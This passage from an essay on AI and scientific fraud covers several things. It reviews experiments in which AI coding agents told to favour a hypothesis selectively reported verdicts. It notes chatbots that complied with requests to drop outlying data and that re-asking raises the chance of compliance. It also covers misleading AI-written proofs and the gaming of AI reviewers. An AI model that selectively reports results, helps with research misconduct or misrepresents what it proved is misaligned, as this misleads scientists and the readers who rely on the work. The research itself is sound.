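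The most direct challenge to Miao and colleagues is *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration survey. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed the methods they used, but not their average estimates or their verdicts on whether immigration reduces support for welfare. When Claude Code was explicitly told to favour results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

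An analyst needs a rule to turn many estimates into one verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. Claude Code reached its new verdicts mainly by leaving out such a rule rather than loosening one. A reader who compared only the numbers would have missed the change.

The studies' results on the effect of beliefs probably differ because the studies required different amounts of selection. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models and report one. They also reminded each agent of its perspective before every round, and the immigration descriptions encouraged it to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Bertran and colleagues let agents decide how much to explore, and told those with a favourable view to keep to sound practice and be open about how strong the evidence was. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced,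 which would not reveal a biased choice of one. Miao and colleagues' own experiment fits this explanation, since beliefs made little difference in the first round, before agents had results to react to and choose from.

The comparisons also differed in how easily they could detect an effect. Bertran and colleagues mainly measured yes-or-no verdicts, which often stay the same when an estimate shifts slightly. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration view with neutral instructions rather than with the opposite view, so the gap they see should be only about half as large. Someone could settle the matter by repeating Miao and colleagues' experiment without the reminders and letting the agents stop when they chose.

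The evidence about people is divided too. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier studies, including the original report on the 73 immigration teams, that found only a weak relationship between researchers' prior beliefs and their results. Miao and colleagues took their benchmark gap from a later reanalysis of those teams by George Borjas and Nate Breznau. If that reanalysis overstates the influence of ideology, matching 72% of the gap does not show that agents behave like people.

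Refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. Kawahara and Iwase (2026) tested three AI systems in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"). Claude consistently refused clearly improper requests, such as removing outlying data after seeing the result, but ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. If ChatGPT's responses to repeated requests were independent, a user who asked five times would have about an 83% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

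All three systems went along with more doubtful practices, such as stopping data collection at a convenient moment, at least 75% of the time. Many researchers do this themselves, so a user is unlikely to notice that the system should have objected.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other plausible analyses of the same data would give. The m stands for "multiverse", a term statisticians use for the full set of reasonable analyses. For a reported result t,

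m = 2 × the smaller of (the share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (the share with a result of t or more).

The doubling follows the usual convention for p-values and allows for extreme results in either direction. A statistician calculates a p-value by keeping the analysis fixed and asking how the result would vary with new data, and an m-value by keeping the data fixed and varying the analysis.

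To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected about 6,000 models from 60 agents. A third of the agents had one view on the question, a third had the opposing view, and a third had none. After AI review, 4,392 models remained. The whole collection cost about $100, and anyone can use it to assess any number of claims about the same question.

One human team had reported an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its p-value would be practically zero, so chance variation in the sample is a poor explanation for the result. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative, so the team's conclusion depended heavily on its choice of analysis.

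The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so a researcher could have published a significant effect in either direction. Measured by effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A reader who relied on one published interval would therefore badly underestimate the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these analyses had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

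### Who decides what is plausible

Those human results could also have looked extreme by the agents' standards because people use a wider range of methods, even if nobody selected which results to report. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had not tried. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched than those of human teams on several outcomes. The human teams had also reported about 21 analyses each, not just one favourite.

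An m-value depends on whose analyses are used for comparison. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, 3.8% of Claude Code's estimates were positive and significant, compared with 15.8% of Codex's and 19.4% of those from a sample of human teams. A positive result could therefore look rare among Claude Code's analyses but ordinary among the others. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which is reassuring for this dataset but may not hold for others.

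The collection also depends on the reviewers, who decide which analyses to keep. Miao and colleagues' experts often disagreed about which to keep, so another panel might have chosen a different set. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards chosen, and that agents may share blind spots from their training.

A common analysis isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, and 98% of analyses of coffee and health fail to adjust for smoking. The 2% that do adjust might give a very different result, with an m-value of 0.04 or less, but they would be the ones to believe. A low m-value is a good reason to ask an author why they chose that analysis, but not to reject the paper before hearing the answer.

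If journals set a threshold for m-values, it would also be easy to get around. About 83% of the agents' own significant results had m-values of 0.05 or more, so an author could search for a result that was both significant and unremarkable.

Similar choices arise when researchers use language models to produce data. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 66 ways of setting up a model to stand in for survey respondents. Depending on the setup, the correlation between patterns in the model's answers and patterns in real people's answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could adjust such settings until they got the result they wanted. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit in advance to a plan for the next model, presumably because nobody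 can tune settings on a model they do not yet have.

Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish the exact instructions they gave an agent, along with the code and data. Miao and colleagues point out that agents can keep a log of every model they try, which human analysts rarely do. But each log covers only one run, so an author who ran 50 agents could share just one of the logs.

A journal that runs its own agents doesn't depend on the author's record. Bertran and colleagues tried something close to this with one human team's study of football referees. They gave agents the method the team described and let the agents fill in the rest. The estimates clustered around the team's published figure, so the choices the team didn't describe evidently made little difference. At about $100 a question, a journal could afford such a test for any important paper whose authors shared their data.

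## Which features of false work AI systems can reproduce at scale

Selective analysis was one of several features that helped false work gain acceptance in the earlier cases, and AI agents can now do it for very little money. A language model can also write a plausible claim, a polished paper or a 200-page proof for far less than it would cost to pay a person. It can't by itself supply a crystal for another laboratory to test, a colleague who watched the experiment, or a reputation built over decades.

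### Fit with expectation

Schön knew which superconducting temperatures physicists would believe because he had trained as one. The grievance studies hoaxers had to read the literature of the fields they imitated. Language models are trained on a great deal of published research, so an outsider can now use one to find out in minutes what specialists expect.

The best evidence that AI systems can reproduce what specialists find plausible comes from honest research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, then asked the people who had written them to grade the results. Both graders noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. Two projects can't establish a rate, but a system that proposes what specialists would have tried can probably also judge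 what they would find believable. That ability would help a fabricator who doesn't know the field more than one like Schön, who did.

People can also be too ready to believe good news about AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, immediately replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. People at an AI company hoped to hear such a claim, but Bloom could refute it quickly because it was public and he knew what his list meant.

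### Academic style

The grievance studies hoaxers practised for months to write convincing imitations. SCIgen's papers took little effort to produce, but they would not have fooled a specialist who read them. AI systems can now write papers that get past some referees. Kirgis and colleagues describe AI Scientist-v2, whose makers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the makers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. A leading language-technology conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the referees.

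A few accepted papers are weak evidence of how good an AI system is, because its developer can submit many and mention only the successes. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance. It tested no human experts, so we can't infer from it how often a specialist would have been fooled.

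Specialists were much harder to please in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They searched the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. The specialists who graded the agents' two papers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", even though the researchers had asked the agents for a clearer version. The other objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

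These rejections are some comfort, but they don't show that experts would catch a fabricated paper. The graders had spent months on the same questions, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents were also trying to do real research. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. When experiments failed, the agents gave up their more attractive claims and reported negative findings, whereas a fabricator could have reported success.

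Someone would have to mix fabricated papers with genuine ones and give them, unlabelled, to human specialists. Neither research team did this.

### Invented data and selected analyses

Schön and LaCour both reused existing numbers, presumably because it was easier than inventing thousands of new ones that agreed with each other. Programmers could generate artificial data long before language models existed, so AI mainly reduces the skill and time required. An AI system could probably keep invented results consistent throughout a paper, and referees rarely look beyond the paper. But *BadScientist* tested how AI reviewers judge papers, not whether a specialist with the raw files could tell that the papers were false.

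The evidence on selective analysis is much more direct, because Miao and colleagues recorded agents trying many models and reporting ones that reviewers mostly accepted. Experts sometimes notice this selection. One grader recruited by Kirgis and colleagues wrote that an agent's results seemed clearly to come from "post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data.

### Proofs that take longer to check than to write

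Kapranov and Voevodsky needed years of training to write their false proof, and 29 years passed before anyone confidently identified the faulty sentence. AI has made long arguments much cheaper to write, but not much easier for a person to read. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for an earlier model, or $200 each. The estimate excludes the work of the people who turned the solutions into manuscripts. Experts then had nearly 250 pages to read. Scientific American reports that, according to these experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

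Earlier in the year, many AI proofs were wrong. In February OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Experts judged about five of the ten solutions correct, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine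 Invented*, surveyed 38 of the groups and found that some manuscripts ran to 170–200 pages and some depended on others nobody had checked. No journal had reviewed any of the manuscripts.

### What checking has found in the 722 manuscripts

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credits experts with spotting the error. The case shows why a large group of related manuscripts is weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

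Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints for which he gives results. A mistake in a preprint need not overturn its main result. Finding mistakes in all 11 may also not be unusual, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker had flagged mistakes in nearly every published AI paper it read. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his group's systems, which gives him an interest in its success.

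Mathematicians have had time to read only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

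At least one result became useful before anyone had checked it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim said the result had simplified his work by removing technical obstacles. In late November the proof was still unchecked, and he didn't know whether anybody understood it. If the proof fails, work that relies on it will have to be redone.

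Nobody has published an error rate for the whole release. The three withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4% of it, but that counts only what people found in a day. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, and the number of failures matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and the company's checks missed 1% of those proofs. The release would then contain 36 false results, equal to about a tenth of its 372 groups.

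### What a Lean proof leaves open

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae. For these, a person mainly has to check that the formal theorem matches the intended claim.

The written paper may also contain a different proof from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factors the expression as

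(x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 this equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are

(x − 1)²(x + 1),

which can't be negative for the values in question. When they asked the chatbot to write the false argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written one was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI released in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean version proves only a weaker result. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports OpenAI's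 reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician can rely on the main theorem but should be careful about borrowing a lemma from the written proof.

Formal verification still removes much of the advantage a false proof gains from being long. In November Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. It passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), although no full review by human mathematicians had been documented.

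### Reputation, samples and witnesses

A scientist usually builds a reputation over decades, and that reputation can strongly affect how others judge a paper, as the finance experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed. An AI system has no such record of its own, but the people and companies behind it do.

The 722 manuscripts probably received more attention because of OpenAI's name than they would have for their writing. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, described some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague told the mathematician Melissa Lee that a paper on one of his favourite problems "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor, as she recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

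Experts can also lend credibility to an AI result while being open about the limits of what they checked. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. They checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But they added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. A reader who hears only that five physicists approved the proof may assume they read and understood all of it.

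Green and Mehra put their names on studies whose raw data they had not seen. Someone with an AI-written paper could gain credibility in the same way by persuading a respected colleague to sign it. An invented organisation is easier to obtain but has no track record. According to Retraction Watch, a research company that described itself as "never AI" offered the website a guest post but turned out to be entirely AI.

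AI can describe a sample or a witness but can't produce a real one. A working device or an eyewitness would have settled many of the doubts about Schön, but referees usually don't ask for such evidence. Online surveys and computer simulations can't be checked this way, because their evidence consists of files.

The table separates measured results from what we can only infer.

| Feature | Cost to a human author | Measured result | Inference |
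|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with expectation | Learning the field | Agents' early ideas resembled the specialists' in both projects run by Kirgis and colleagues | Outsiders can now write claims that specialists find plausible |
| Academic style | Months of practice for the hoaxers | One of three AI papers scored above a workshop's threshold; specialists rejected both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues | AI can write acceptable prose more easily than it can do good research |
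| Invented, consistent data | Skill and tedious work | AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers in the test by Jiang and colleagues | Human referees would miss many of them too |
| Selective analysis | Months of work for 100 analyses | An agent fitted 100 models for $1.68, and most reports passed review | Journals will receive more selected results |
| Laborious proofs | Months or years | Experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten February solutions correct | The 722 manuscripts contain more errors than people have found |
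| Personal or institutional standing | A career | A famous name cut rejections of a human-written paper; nobody ran the test with AI papers | People and companies can lend their standing to AI work |
| Physical evidence | Real materials and witnesses | None | AI can't supply these, so asking for them remains a useful check |

### How volume changes the number that pass

Even if AI-written papers were no harder to judge than others, more false work could get through because there would be more papers. Suppose a hypothetical field produces 10,000 papers a year, 5% are false, and referees catch half of those, so 250 of the 500 false papers pass. Now suppose AI raises the total to 30,000 papers, 10% are false, and busier referees catch only 40% of those. Then 1,800 of the 3,000 false papers pass.

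The increase is 7.2-fold, and we can split it into three parts:

3 (papers) × 2 (share that is false) × 1.2 (share of false papers that referees miss) = 7.2.

The number of papers affects the total most. If only that number had changed, 750 false papers would have passed. Doubling only the false share would have given 500, and lowering only the catch rate would have given 300. To keep the total at 250 with both the larger number of papers and the doubled false share, referees would have to catch about 92% of the false papers.

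For a reader choosing a single published paper, the share of papers that are false matters more than the total number of papers. If every sound paper is published, about 2.6% of published papers are false at the start and 6.3% at the end. Tripling only the number of papers would leave the figure at 2.6%, while doubling only the false share would raise it to 5.3%.

The false share is also the number we know least about. AI could lower it by helping honest authors find their mistakes. In *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, Sokolov found that 23.6% of retractions in 2025 carried a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. This shows that AI-related papers have been reaching journals in large numbers, but we can't use it to estimate what share of AI-written papers are false, because it covers only retracted papers and doesn't measure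 how many honest authors used AI.

Referees are likely to be busier, because submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast, though AI writing tools can't explain all of the increase. Kirgis and colleagues say that these conferences increasingly send papers to reviewers who are inexperienced or from another specialty. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found it overwhelming just to go through OpenAI's roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

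### Which traces would remain

Sohn and McEuen caught Schön because he had used the same noise more than once, and Kalla found LaCour's first round of answers in an older survey. If an author generates new numbers with software, investigators may have no original to match them to. They might learn to recognise patterns in generated data, as Labbé did with SCIgen's sentences, but they can't rely on this because the patterns may change with each new model.

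Records that the author doesn't control should remain useful for detecting false work for longer. Even if the data in both cases had been more convincing, the survey firm would still not have known about LaCour's project, and the Australian hospitals would still have had no dealings with Surgisphere.

Requests for raw data may become less effective on their own. Miyakawa's requests stopped nearly every paper he had doubts about, perhaps partly because fabricating the missing files would have taken too long. If software can fabricate such files quickly, a complete spreadsheet is weaker evidence that the study took place. A record held by the survey company or stored on the laboratory's instrument would be more convincing.

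Agents' logs can also help, if an author shares all of them. Kirgis and colleagues could look for hidden results because they had each agent's model calls and all its saved code.

### AI systems as checkers

AI systems that make false work easier to produce can also help find it. They already catch many planted errors for less than a dollar a paper, and they can find mistakes that specialists have overlooked. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal into a formal language and reviewed the translations by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven papers, the printed theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Such audits are especially useful for Lean proofs, where the translation still needs checking.

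AI checkers don't necessarily raise many false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported errors in 29 AI-written proofs of classical propositions, and human experts confirmed errors in 26 of those proofs. In the other three, the judge had mistaken a difference from the human proof for an error.

An AI review that finds no errors offers limited reassurance. Liu describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one, although it ran on an older model than at least one of those systems. Liu is promoting OSVerify, so the comparison may overstate its advantage, but the case still shows that repeated reviews can miss the same mistake.

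AI reviewers can also find the right faults without recognising how serious they are. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the human graders' objections but mixed them with numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A human author could also submit a paper to several AI reviewers and mention only the most favourable review.

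Authors can also run the checkers before they submit a paper. This helps honest authors correct mistakes, but it lets fabricators remove inconsistencies, much as Schön's referees told him which measurements would make his claims more convincing. A journal that relied on the same checkers would then find fewer problems in the paper, but would be no closer to knowing whether anyone had done the experiment.
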